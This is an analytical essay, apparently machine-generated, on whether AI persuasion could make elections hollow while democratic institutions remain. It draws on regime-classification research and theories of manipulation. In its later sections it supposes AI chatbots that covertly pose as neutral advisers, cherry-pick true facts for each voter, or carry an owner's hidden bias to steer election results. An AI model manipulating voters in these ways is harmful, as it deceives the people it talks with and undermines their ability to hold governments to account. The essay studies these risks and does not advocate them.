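# Could persuasive AI hollow out elections while democratic institutions formally persist?

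## Regimes that hold elections and control the results

Most governments now hold multiparty elections, but in many of these countries the election puts the government at little risk. The opposition campaigns, people vote, officials count the ballots, and the same party stays in office because it secured its advantage beforehand. Its allies own the television stations, public money pays for its campaign, and prosecutors pursue its rivals. Political scientists have studied such regimes closely since the 1990s. Their broadest term for them is electoral autocracy, which means a regime whose multiparty elections fall short of free and fair, so that voting is a poor way to remove the government.

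A newer question is whether artificial intelligence could bring about something similar by another route. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue about politics with millions of people at once, each in a private conversation. If those conversations changed enough votes, whoever directed the models might decide elections without tampering with ballots or interfering with courts or newspapers. To judge how likely that is, it helps to know how existing regimes hold elections while controlling the results, and where scholars draw the line between a flawed democracy and a regime that only resembles one.

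### Dahl's conditions and the four regime types

The usual starting point is the American political theorist Robert Dahl, who asked in 1971 which institutions a large country needs before its citizens have real control over their rulers. He called a country that has them a polyarchy. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, take six guarantees from his work:

- Elected officials: the people who make policy hold their posts by election.
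- Free and fair elections: voting takes place regularly, with little coercion or cheating.
- Freedom of expression: citizens can criticise the government without fear of punishment.
- Alternative sources of information: news reaches citizens from outlets the government does not control.
- Associational autonomy: people can form parties and other groups of their own.
- Inclusive citizenship: practically all adults have the vote and the rights that go with it.

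Freedom of expression, information and association affects an election before anyone reaches a polling station. Lührmann and colleagues include these freedoms because they see accountability as the purpose of elections. For elections to provide it, incumbents (the people or party in office) have to fear that voters will punish them, and they have little to fear from a vote held without those freedoms.

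Their classification is used by the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, which builds its data largely from the judgements of country specialists. A country counts as a democracy only if it meets three conditions. Its elections must score above 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, both for being multiparty in practice and for being free and fair. A score above 2 for free and fair elections means that irregularities did not change the outcome. The country must also score above 0.5 on an index of Dahl's guarantees that runs from 0 to 1. A country that misses any of these thresholds is an autocracy, even if several parties appear on the ballot. Autocracies are classed as electoral or closed according to whether they hold multiparty elections for the legislature and the chief executive at all. To count as liberal, a democracy must also have courts and a legislature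 that restrain the executive, and laws that protect individuals equally.

| Regime type | What sets it apart | Countries, end of 2025 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive, or none with real competition | 35 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but not free and fair ones, or too little freedom around them | 57 | 46% |
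| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with enough freedom to make them count | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | The same, with effective limits on the executive and equality before the law | 31 | 7% |

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Electoral autocracy is the most common type, as it has been for most of the time since the Cold War ended. At the end of 2025, the category included India, Hungary, Türkiye, Serbia and Singapore. Thirteen of the electoral democracies are close enough to the dividing line that they might be autocracies, and eight electoral autocracies might be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

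### Competitive authoritarianism

Electoral autocracy is a wide category that includes Russia and also included Zambia in 2021, when the opposition candidate Hakainde Hichilema beat a sitting president. *Elections Without Democracy* (Levitsky and Way, 2002) used the term competitive authoritarianism for the narrower group of regimes where such a victory is possible. It identified four arenas in which an opposition can still compete: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media. A competitive authoritarian government puts pressure on these arenas but doesn't shut them or keep them only for show, as a dictatorship does. Opposition candidates run for office and sometimes win seats they can use to challenge the government, judges occasionally rule against the president, and independent newspapers print their stories but are sued for libel.

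Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, turned the idea into a full definition. Competitive authoritarian regimes are civilian regimes in which democratic institutions exist and most people see them as the main way to gain power, but the incumbent's abuse of the state gives it a large advantage. Levitsky and Way describe competition in these regimes as "real but unfair". To qualify, a regime must violate at least one of three requirements of democracy: free elections, broad civil liberties, and a reasonably level playing field between government and opposition.

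Levitsky and Way added the level playing field to the standard list. Incumbents everywhere have some advantage in money and attention, so the field counts as uneven only when the government widely abuses state institutions for partisan ends, systematically favours its own side, and thereby seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete. They treat this separately for two reasons. Skewed access to media and money has much of its effect between elections, where people assessing the election itself tend not to look, and some of it violates nobody's rights. An informal deal that brings a newspaper under the ruling party's control, for example, is not a plain attack on press freedom in the way that shutting the newspaper would be. Assessments of elections and rights would tend to miss AI persuasion too, because it could influence voters for years before polling day and need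 not silence anyone.

Levitsky and Way also distinguish competitive authoritarianism from full authoritarianism, under which the opposition has no workable legal route to power. Full authoritarianism includes closed regimes, such as China and Cuba, and what they call hegemonic regimes, which hold elections whose outcome nobody doubts. Their examples of hegemonic regimes are Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War. They consider an election uncompetitive when the government regularly excludes the main opposition candidates, when repression prevents those candidates from campaigning in public, or when fraud is so massive that there is "virtually no observable relationship" between voters' preferences and the official result.

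In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, the authorities falsified about a tenth of the vote. Levitsky and Way estimate that this was enough to change a result but not enough to make voting meaningless. A regime can also belong to this class without committing fraud. Mexico's 1994 election was technically clean, but the ruling party had such a hold on money and media that one scholar compared it to a football match in which one side had eleven players and the referee, and the other had six or seven players. So an election can be unfair even if the votes are counted honestly, as political scientists accepted long before concerns about AI persuasion. AI persuasion would be a stranger case, because it would change voters' preferences while the results still reflected them.

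Many countries have had regimes of this kind, including some that were once working democracies. Levitsky and Way counted 33 in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world. Levitsky and Way (2020) found that ten of the 35 regimes they had followed since the early 1990s had stayed competitive authoritarian throughout. New ones had emerged as democracies decayed in Bolivia, Hungary, the Philippines, Turkey and Venezuela, though Venezuela had since become fully authoritarian.

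Scholars can disagree about whether a country is democratic when its voting is clean but the competition is unfair, as they do about Botswana. Levitsky and Way include it among their 35 competitive authoritarian regimes, although they describe its voting and counting as reasonably clean, because they object to the conditions surrounding the vote. Nord and colleagues call it a stronghold of democracy, one that V-Dem has classed as democratic for more than fifty years. One party governed Botswana for nearly six decades until it lost the 2024 election. Whether its long rule reflected popularity or an unfair advantage depends on how much weight one gives to money and media.

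### The United States in 2026

The same disagreement now extends to the United States. In *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, published in the October issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, Levitsky and Way (2026) argue that the country became competitive authoritarian during Donald Trump's second presidency. On their account, elections remained real, but the administration used federal prosecutors, the FBI and other parts of the government to target news organisations, law firms, universities and individual critics. Partisan redrawing of electoral districts and money coerced from companies skewed the competition further. Using the eleven criteria they had applied to their original 35 regimes, they rated the American case as comparable to Hungary under Viktor Orbán and far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s.

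Levitsky had held this view for some time. In a February story on Michigan Public (2026), he described "a mild form of competitive authoritarianism" that he thought was reversible. One of his examples was the administration's threat against Disney, ABC's parent company, in September 2025, after the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel commented on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

By contrast, Nord and colleagues at V-Dem still class the United States as an electoral democracy, though they write about it with unusual alarm. The country's score on their Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. It dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179 nations in a single year and lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over half a century. The index's component for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 over the two years, and its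 component for the legislature's power to restrain the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025 alone. Even so, V-Dem's margin of error for the United States extends up towards liberal democracy rather than down towards autocracy.

The two groups of specialists reached such different conclusions about the same year partly because of timing. V-Dem's experts rescore the quality of elections only in years that have one, so the American election-quality scores for 2025 rest on the vote of November 2024, which Nord and colleagues regard as free and fair. Because those scores were fixed, there was a limit to how far the country's rating could fall. The midterms of November 2026 are the first national elections since then, and their quality will enter the scores for that year.

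The rest of the answer is that the two groups use different definitions. V-Dem's first two gates concern the election itself, and a country that passes them can lose a good deal of freedom in other areas before its index falls below 0.5. Systematic abuse of the state against opponents is enough to meet Levitsky and Way's definition, even if the voting has not deteriorated. The two groups largely agree on what has happened, and Nord and colleagues cite Levitsky in support of their own assessment.

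Polity, an older index, gives a third classification. According to Forking Paths' *Is American democracy doomed?*, it stopped classifying the United States as a democracy early in 2025 and placed it "at the cusp of autocracy". Polity's scale has a broad middle band between democracy and autocracy, so a country that loses its democracy rating is not necessarily rated an autocracy.

Other scholars think the charge of authoritarianism is wrong. *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?* (2025), an essay in the journal *American Affairs* co-written by the political scientist Julian G. Waller, accuses Levitsky and Way of "conceptual stretching", or widening a term until it is no longer precise. Levitsky and Way built their concept from cases such as Serbia under Slobodan Milošević and Peru under Alberto Fujimori, where governments had compliant courts and parliaments and a press tilted in their favor.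 The United States has well-funded opposition parties, state governments in opposition hands, hostile newspapers and judges who block the president's orders. In 2024, the essay adds, the governing party outspent its challenger and lost. If some private interest is bending the American state to its own ends, the essay argues, a better term is state capture, which can exist in a working democracy.

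Some of this is now dated, because Waller and his colleagues wrote in June 2025. They were answering an earlier *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Levitsky and Way forecast that American democracy would probably break down, whereas the October 2026 article makes a claim about what has happened since. The 2024 election is also weaker evidence than it looks for both Waller and V-Dem, because a different administration was in office then.

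A deeper disagreement concerns what would count as proof. The essay holds that lasting uncertainty over who will win an election is the mark of democracy, and that no authoritarian regime allows it. Levitsky and Way have written since 2002 about authoritarian regimes in which oppositions sometimes win. By their definition, a Republican defeat would not show that the election had been fair.

The *American Affairs* essay is more convincing about the number of independent centres of power in the United States, and Levitsky and Way largely agree. They doubt that the new regime will last, because American wealth, private business and civil society weaken the effect of the government's abuses, and they expect an incumbent's loss of office after an election to open the way back to democracy. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* supports the economic part of that forecast by comparing the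 country with Hungary, the richest backsliding country to have become authoritarian. Income per head in 2024 was $25,703 in Hungary and $89,678 in the United States.

### The argument in six premises

In all of these disputed cases, a government has pressured judges, broadcasters, companies or officials, and left evidence for scholars to argue over. A hollow election, as the term is used here, would involve no such pressure. Parties would organise freely, the courts would work and the count would be honest, but the result would still depend mainly on what some controller wanted, and little on voters' interests or the government's record. The controller is whoever directs the persuasion, which might be a government, a party, a company or its owner, or a foreign state.

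The argument that AI could produce hollow elections depends on all six of its premises, so it is less likely to be true than it sounds when told as a story. If each premise had a four-in-five chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would be true about one time in four. The chances are probably not independent, since an AI persuasive enough to satisfy the third premise would also make the fifth more plausible, but the premises are still worth examining one at a time.

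1. Some regimes control results while holding elections. The record of electoral autocracies bears this out, provided that "control" means a heavy advantage and not a guarantee. Zambia's president had the advantage in 2021 and lost.

2. Shaping beliefs does a real part of that work. Such regimes also jail rivals, buy votes and spend public money on their own campaigns. If force and cash did nearly all of it, a machine for persuasion would replace only a small part of the apparatus.

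3. AI can move enough voters outside the laboratory. People in an experiment have agreed to sit through a conversation about politics. Much of an electorate would never start one, and those who did would hear from a great many other sources before they voted.

4. One side can hold that power without being offset. Rival parties can hire models too. If their efforts roughly cancel, elections may become noisier or more expensive, but no controller gets to choose the winner.

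5. The effect survives bad government and organised opposition. Voters feel prices, hospital queues and wars directly, whatever a chatbot tells them, and an opposition that sees itself losing has every reason to unite and campaign in person.

6. Existing checks would miss it or fail to stop it. Courts, election commissions, journalists, foreign observers and projects such as V-Dem all look for signs of unfairness. The premise is false if any of them would notice a hollow election in time and have the means to act.

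## When persuasion makes an election hollow and when it does not

Parties exist partly to change people's minds. A candidate who persuades a town to support her plan for its hospital has done nothing wrong, even if the town would have voted the other way without her, and it isn't obvious why that should change if a chatbot does the persuading. So effective persuasion can't be enough to make an election hollow. Research on rigged elections can help identify what else is needed, because political scientists have compiled a fairly complete list of what can go wrong.

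### Schedler's chain of democratic choice

*The Menu of Manipulation* (Schedler 2002) describes a democratic election as a chain of seven links, from the powers of the office at stake to what happens after the count. Rulers have found ways to break every link.

| Link | What it requires | How rulers have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The vote decides who holds real power | In Guatemala in the late 1980s and Chile after Pinochet, the army kept some policies out of elected hands |
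| Free supply | Citizens can form parties and stand for office | Presidents of Kenya, Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire used nationality rules to keep out their most serious rivals |
| Free demand | Voters form their preferences freely and can learn about the alternatives | Repression, and denying the opposition fair access to media and money |
| Inclusion | All adults can vote | Registration and identity rules that look universal but shut some groups out |
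| Insulation | Voters can express their choice without pressure | Intimidation and vote buying |
| Integrity | Officials count honestly and weigh votes equally | Fraud, or rules such as the Mexican one that let the ruling party keep its majority with little more than a third of the vote |
| Irreversibility | Winners take office and finish their terms | Coups, and armies that overrule elected governments |

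A hollow election would leave six of these links intact. Only free demand, which concerns how voters form their preferences, would be in doubt.

Schedler's principle for that link is that citizens who vote on "induced preferences" are as constrained as citizens who choose from a rigged set of alternatives. The violations he listed under it, repression and unfair access to media and money, are narrower than the principle, because both work by keeping the opposition's message from voters. A persuader that adds its own arguments and blocks nobody else's might violate the principle without committing either of these violations, and most of the difficulty about AI lies in such cases.

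Schedler argues that one broken link is enough to make an election undemocratic even if the other six hold, just as multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other numbers are. He reserves this verdict for gross violations and grants that no democracy fully meets these norms. If any influence on voters' preferences counted as a break, every election would fail, since every campaign has some influence. He thinks that where to place the threshold is a matter of judgement, and he gives little guidance on where persuasion would cross it.

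Rulers have a reason to confine the damage to one or two links. Schedler (2006), in *Patterns of Repression and Manipulation*, pointed out that electoral autocrats need to control the result and also need people to believe in it, so they should manipulate no more than necessary. His example of restraint was Singapore, whose government stifled free speech and relied on discriminatory electoral rules but respected due process and the integrity of the vote. Egypt under Hosni Mubarak used nearly every method at once, so not all rulers show this restraint. Mexico's long-ruling party, the PRI, changed methods as reforms closed off its options. Schedler's earlier essay traces its shift from ballot fraud in the 1980s to exploiting its advantage in money and media, and then to local vote buying and intimidation, which mostly failed. A party in that position today might well try AI persuasion.

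Dahl, whose guarantees underlie V-Dem's classification, also proposed a standard for this part of an election, which he called enlightened understanding. Within the time a decision allows, every citizen should have adequate and equal opportunities to learn what the alternatives are, what would probably follow from each, and which she really prefers. This requires more than access to alternative sources of information, because citizens also need the opportunity to work out their own preferences.

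Dahl's criterion is still a standard about opportunities, though, and a voter who ignores three good newspapers has had the opportunity to learn from them. An AI assistant could widen voters' opportunities by explaining a party's tax plan at midnight to someone who would never have read it. It could also take up the time voters need to use those opportunities. If a voter has one evening for the election and spends it with a persuader, the newspapers are still on sale but make no difference to her. The criterion describes what voters are owed, but it doesn't help much in deciding when a persuader has taken it from them.

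### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion here means any attempt to change what people believe or prefer by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Deception is narrower still and means planting a false belief. Many writers use "persuasion" only for the honest kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them.

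*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily find out. The paper treats deception as a special case. For example, a person who wants the house cleaned might falsely tell their partner that a parent is coming to visit. The same person could also manipulate without lying, by playing on the partner's guilt or framing the facts to their own advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a medical example of framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die.

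The idea of hidden influence fits AI assistants fairly well. Susser and colleagues observe that once people are used to a tool, they stop noticing it and focus only on what it gives them. Someone who asks an assistant which candidate would do more for renters is thinking about rent, and probably not about who trained the assistant.

The definition works less well for influence that nobody hides. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voiceover hints that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Any viewer could see its purpose, yet people still cite it as a textbook case of manipulation.

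An alternative is to judge persuasion by the quality of the reasons it offers. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted by Noggle, says a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones and cares about them only as "causal levers". The political theorist Keith Dowding says honest persuasion requires speakers to rely on the reasons that convinced them and to be willing to change their own minds. A politician who privately fears that immigrants will vote for the other party, but talks to voters about immigrant crime, breaks Dowding's rules even if the crime figures are right.

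Language models fit these rules badly. Noggle already wonders whose beliefs should count when dozens of people work on one campaign advertisement. A model trained to win votes would pick whichever argument worked on each listener, and it isn't clear that those arguments ever convinced anyone behind the campaign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to treat systems that lack human intentions. One can drop intention from the definition of manipulation, hold that software manipulates only in a loose sense, or follow the philosopher Michael Klenk, who defines manipulation as influence that disregards whether it shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants. Klenk's definition is useful in practice because a company couldn't escape the charge by saying it never told its model to mislead anybody.

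This debate only partly settles whether an election is hollow, because manipulation is a fault in how someone's mind was changed, while hollowness is a fault in what decides the result. Either can occur without the other. A canvasser who lies to one pensioner wrongs him but doesn't make the election hollow. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation threatens democracy because democratic institutions exist to register people's independent decisions. They are surely right about manipulation on a large scale, but even an accurate count of manipulated voters wouldn't be enough to tell whether anyone had gained control of the result.

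### A counterfactual test

Two of the definitions that Noggle reviews suggest the start of a better test. The political theorist Robert Goodin compares what a person chose with her "putative will", what she would have chosen if nobody had manipulated her. James Fishkin, who studies public deliberation, calls a message manipulative if its purpose is to change a person's views in a way she wouldn't accept after thinking about it under good conditions. Both definitions compare a real voter with a hypothetical one, and a similar comparison is possible for an entire election.

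An election is hollow if the winner would change with the controller's wishes but would stay the same if the government's record or the voters' interests were different. Two hypothetical comparisons can test this. The first keeps the controller's wishes fixed and changes the things an election ought to respond to. For example, would another party have won if the government had closed hospitals instead of building them, or if a region had lost its main employer and its people now needed different policies? The second keeps the actual record and interests and changes only whom the controller wants to win.

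Suppose that, without any controller involved, a good record gives the government 54% of the vote and a bad one gives it 46%. Suppose also that a weak controller can move that share by two points in either direction, and a strong one by six.

| Government's record | Controller's wish | Vote with a weak controller | Vote with a strong controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep the government | 56% | 60% |
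| Good | Remove the government | 52% | 48% |
| Bad | Keep the government | 48% | 52% |
| Bad | Remove the government | 44% | 40% |

With the weak controller, the government wins whenever its record is good, but with the strong one, it wins whenever the controller wants it to. Voters punish a bad record by the same eight points in both cases. A researcher could therefore correctly find that voters react to hospital closures even if the election is hollow.

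The amount of persuasion needed to make an election hollow also depends on how much the government's record affects the vote. In a country where most voters stay with their party whatever happens, the record might shift the result by only one point either way, and even the weak controller would be strong enough to keep the government in office. If the government lost fifteen points after losing a war, even the strong controller couldn't save it. Hollowness therefore comes in degrees, and a useful measure of it is how badly a government could perform before the controller could no longer keep it in office.

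Governments always want to stay in office, so when a government controls the persuasive tools, we cannot test their influence by imagining that it wanted a different result. We can instead imagine that the opposition had the same tools, or that nobody had them. If the government would still have won, it is popular.

Varying the government's record and the controller's wishes separately matters because the two may move together in practice. A newspaper might always support competent governments and oppose incompetent ones, and its readers might always follow its advice. Election results would then match the government's record for as long as the editor kept those standards. But if the editor changed sides while the record stayed the same, the other party would win. Dahl defined power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, and by that definition the editor has a great deal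 of it.

Since nobody can rerun a real election with a different record in office, the nearest substitutes are cases where a record changed sharply while the persuaders kept backing the same side, or where a powerful persuader switched sides.

### Honest, matched and wise persuaders

A government's AI persuader could try to win over voters without saying anything false. It might tell a nurse about the new wing at her hospital but leave out the three clinics that closed, and tell her neighbour, who runs a shop, about a cut in business taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the choice of facts may itself be manipulative, so whether the AI has manipulated these voters is open to argument.

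Whether persuasion makes an election hollow depends on how far the truth restrains the persuader. A good government has more true achievements to boast about than a bad one, so a pro-government persuader limited to the truth should be less effective when the government's record is worse. If so, honesty protects the link between the record and the election result, as well as being valuable to each voter. But the government of a large country does thousands of things. A system that could find three welcome facts for every voter about even the worst government would make the result hollow without lying. This is plausible, since in experiments Simon describes, the models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive.

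If two parties have equally strong persuaders and both manipulate freely, many voters end up with preferences that fail both Goodin's test and Fishkin's. But if the two efforts offset each other across the electorate, the remaining difference comes from the record and from what voters need, and neither party can choose the result. Whether rival efforts offset each other in practice is an empirical question, but even in theory this outcome requires two further conditions.

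The persuaders have to disagree. If the people who fund both want to keep a subject out of politics, such as how they are taxed, competition between the parties won't bring it in. The persuaders' strength also has to be steady. If each could shift twenty points, and luck or a new technique left one of them five points ahead in any given year, that lead would outweigh a government record worth four points. No controller would be choosing the winner, so the election wouldn't be hollow in the sense used here, but it would be something like a lottery, and a government would gain little by governing well.

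The last persuader is wise and steers people towards votes they would endorse if they had a month to study the issues. Fishkin would not object. Susser and colleagues would still object if it worked covertly, because they think manipulation harms people by interfering with how they decide, even when it leaves them better off. They quote the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

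Whether the wise persuader makes an election hollow depends on why people follow it. If they follow it because its advice is good, and would notice and stop if the advice became bad, it resembles a trusted doctor, and the result still depends on their interests. If they would follow any advice it gave, and the advice happens to be good, the result depends on the goodwill of whoever directs it, and would change if that person sold the company or had a change of mind. Rule by people who supposedly know best is called guardianship, and Dahl (1989) discussed it among the adversaries of democracy. A guardian who governed through persuasion would win every election even though the votes were counted fairly.

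### Three scenarios

These distinctions are easier to apply to particular arrangements, and three of them cover most of what people fear.

In scenario A, a government has openly captured the media. Its allies own the main television stations, state advertising goes to friendly newspapers, and the opposition struggles to get on the air. This familiar case resembles Mexico in 1994 and requires no AI. It breaks Schedler's free-demand link by denying the opposition fair access to media, which is one of the violations he lists. Voters may never learn enough about a bad record to punish it. But they usually know who owns the stations and can allow for the bias.

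In scenario B, a government persuades through AI while the press stays formally free. Critical newspapers publish what they like and the opposition advertises freely, but the governing party's chatbots hold millions of private conversations, which win enough votes to keep it in power whatever it does. If the state pays for the chatbots, the party has misused public money, which existing definitions of an uneven playing field cover. The case is harder if the party pays with lawful donations. Voters still have access to alternative sources, though too few are persuaded by them, and none of Schedler's listed violations obviously applies.

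Scenario B includes both open and covert persuasion. Voters can treat a chatbot that says it belongs to a party with the same suspicion as a party canvasser. A chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser is manipulative by almost any definition. The covert form is worse for the person talking to it, but if both changed the same number of votes, they would equally weaken the link between the government's record and the election result.

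In scenario C, a private owner of widely used AI assistants steers election results while parties still alternate in office. People consult the assistants about everything, including elections, and the owner makes them slightly favour whichever party has promised what the owner wants. That might be the governing party in one election and the opposition in the next. A foreign state that gained influence over the assistants could do the same.

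Scenario C would be very hard to recognise because parties would still alternate in power. Schedler repeats the political scientist Adam Przeworski's well-known formula that democracy is a system in which parties lose elections. Parties would still lose elections in scenario C, and each defeat would look like voters removing a government they disliked. A better sign might appear before the vote, if parties of both left and right adopted the owner's position on a subject where voters had never asked for a change. The closest match in Schedler's chain is tutelage, in which elected politicians answer to people nobody elected. Schedler had in mind generals, who constrain governments after the election, whereas the owner's influence would work through the voters themselves.

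A version of scenario C could arise without a controller. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warned that even weak political biases in widely used models could noticeably shift the distribution of beliefs among the people who rely on them. Such a bias might come from the training data or a safety procedure without anyone intending it. An election result would then depend partly on an engineering accident, which is bad but isn't control, because nobody could aim the bias at the next election. It could become control quite easily if the model's owner discovered the bias and chose to keep it.

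Summerfield and colleagues also reported that the main models at the time gave carefully balanced answers in ordinary use and often refused to take sides. This is evidence against anyone running scenario C then. But developers have to decide when their models should take sides, so they already have part of the capacity that scenario C requires, though they mostly try to use it evenly.

### Did voters ever have preferences of their own?

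All of this assumes that voters have a will of their own for a controller to override. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter doubted that. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that what passes for the will of the people is largely a "manufactured will", which politicians and interest groups make with the methods of commercial advertising. He concluded that the people's will is a product of politics and cannot drive it. If he was right, AI would only be a newer tool for manufacturing that will, and it makes no sense to ask what voters would have wanted without AI.

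Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels make a related argument, with a great deal of evidence, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that most people vote according to social identity and party loyalty and take many of their opinions from the party afterwards. When voters do judge the government's record, they judge it poorly. They reward income growth in the months before an election and forget most of the term, and they punish governments for droughts and floods. Achen and Bartels even found that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey beach towns in 1916 after a series of shark attacks, though Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later re-examined the evidence and found little support for that result. The broader finding doesn't depend on the shark result, and it poses a problem for the counterfactual test, because if election results barely follow the government's record to begin with,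 persuasion has little to hollow out.

Another difficulty is that a national electorate may have no single will for anyone to distort. The political scientist William Riker, whose work Noggle discusses, describes an aviation club whose chairman arranged a series of votes so that the members leased the aircraft he preferred. Different voting orders would have produced different winners, so the club as a whole had no single preference, and Riker saw nothing wrong with the chairman choosing the order that suited him.

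Some influences are still worse than others. Noggle makes this point about electoral districts. There may be no single correct way to draw them, but some ways are much less legitimate than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't allowed to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, voters have always picked up opinions from parents, priests, unions and television, but that doesn't entitle one organisation to set out to supply all their opinions.

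The better reply is that democracy can work even when persuasion shapes voters' preferences, provided the persuaders compete. Schumpeter thought so himself, since he defined democracy as a method in which leaders gain the power to decide by competing for people's votes. If a government ruins the hospitals, its rivals stand to gain by telling voters, including those who would never have looked up its record. This works as long as voters are open to more than one side and the facts make some difference to which side sounds more convincing.

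Competition also helps when voters behave as Achen and Bartels describe. Voters who punish governments for droughts and other random events sometimes remove a decent one, but they remove bad ones too, and no government can be confident of surviving the next such event. Achen and Bartels count the eventual defeat of ruling parties as a benefit of elections, even when the reasons are arbitrary. A controller would remove that benefit, including for voters who respond weakly to a government's record, because it could push them the same way every time. Such voters may also be easier to control.

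The reply shows that ordinary campaigning, including campaigning by AI, doesn't make elections hollow merely by shaping what people want. It is less reassuring about the scenarios, because it depends on competition among persuaders. In scenario A, the government has suppressed that competition. In scenario B, the competition is lawful and open, but the reply holds only if the opposition can actually change minds, which the right to publish doesn't guarantee. Scenario C is more troubling because the parties really do compete. If most voters take their political advice from assistants with a single owner, the parties are competing for that owner's support, and the owner chooses between them however hard they campaign.

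## How much of the control came from shaping beliefs

Of the three scenarios, only open media capture has a track record, so it offers the best evidence of what persuasion can do for a government that wants to stay in office. The effect of persuasion has to be separated from that of other tactics, because governments that captured television also handed out public money, rewrote electoral rules and pressured judges. A ballot doesn't show whether a voter backed the ruling party because the evening news convinced her or because her village would otherwise lose its new road.

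### Winning without changing minds

Mexico's PRI, which governed from 1929 until 2000, shows how effectively a party can use public money to stay in power. *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), by the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni, describes a system in which towns that supported the party received federal money and towns that elected the opposition risked losing it. The best-known scheme, the National Solidarity Programme of the early 1990s, spent a little over 1% of national income a year on projects such as roads, schools and electricity. A villager could think the opposition more honest and more capable and still vote for the PRI, because she expected the money to stop if she didn't.

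The belief that the PRI would win did matter a great deal in Magaloni's account. The party sought huge margins even when a narrow victory would have kept it in office, because politicians who thought it unbeatable had no reason to leave and run against it. This belief concerns how other people will vote, so it can survive even where hardly anyone admires the government.

Kenneth Greene, in *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007), put more weight on the PRI's advantage in money and jobs, which it drew from a state that owned more than 1,100 companies in 1982. Opposition parties could offer neither, so people who wanted a political career joined the PRI, and those who joined the opposition tended to have unusually strong convictions. They chose candidates and policies too far to the left or right for the average voter. The PRI therefore faced weak opponents without having to ban them, and Greene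 thought this explained more of its long rule than fraud or repression did. Some of the money paid for campaigning, which is persuasion, but much of the benefit came from the opposition's weakness.

In Hungary, much of the control came from the electoral rules. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, won two thirds of the seats in 2010 and passed a new electoral law the following year without needing opposition votes. The law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the districts, and abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties could unite behind one candidate. The official results of the 2014 election show the effect. The last column gives the seats each party would have won if all 199 had been divided in proportion to the list vote.

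| Party | List vote | District seats | List seats | Total | If proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz and its ally | 44.9% | 96 | 37 | 133 | 93 |
| Left alliance | 25.6% | 10 | 28 | 38 | 53 |
| Jobbik (far right) | 20.2% | 0 | 23 | 23 | 42 |
| LMP (green) | 5.3% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Fidesz won 66.8% of parliament with 133 seats, exactly the number it needed to change the constitution alone. Most of the seats it won beyond its share of the vote came from the districts, where the left and Jobbik split the opposition vote.

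Any system of single-member districts can do this. Britain's Labour Party won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote in 2024, and few people thought it had rigged the election. Hungary's new law also included a rule called winner compensation, which is harder to defend. Countries that combine districts with party lists sometimes add votes for losing candidates to their parties' list totals, to help parties that are underrepresented in district seats. Hungary also added the votes that winning candidates had not needed. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar of Hungarian law, attributes six of Fidesz's seats in 2014 to this rule, so without it the party would have had a comfortable majority but not two thirds.

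Electoral rules increase the power a party gains from persuasion. A party that can rewrite the constitution with 45% of the vote needs to win fewer votes through its television stations.

Other governments have used cruder methods. Daniel Ortega's government in Nicaragua arrested seven people who had hoped to run against him in 2021, and the official count then gave him about three quarters of the vote. Milder intimidation can still reach millions of people. In 2004 the Venezuelan government circulated a list of the several million voters who had signed a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and three colleagues matched the list to household surveys and reported in *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011) that signers' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points after the list was released.

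Courts and election commissions matter because they decide who may run and whose complaints succeed. Peru's constitution limited presidents to two terms, but Alberto Fujimori stood for a third in 2000 after the judges on the National Elections Board allowed it. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reproduces a receipt in which a member of that board acknowledges receiving $15,000 from the secret police.

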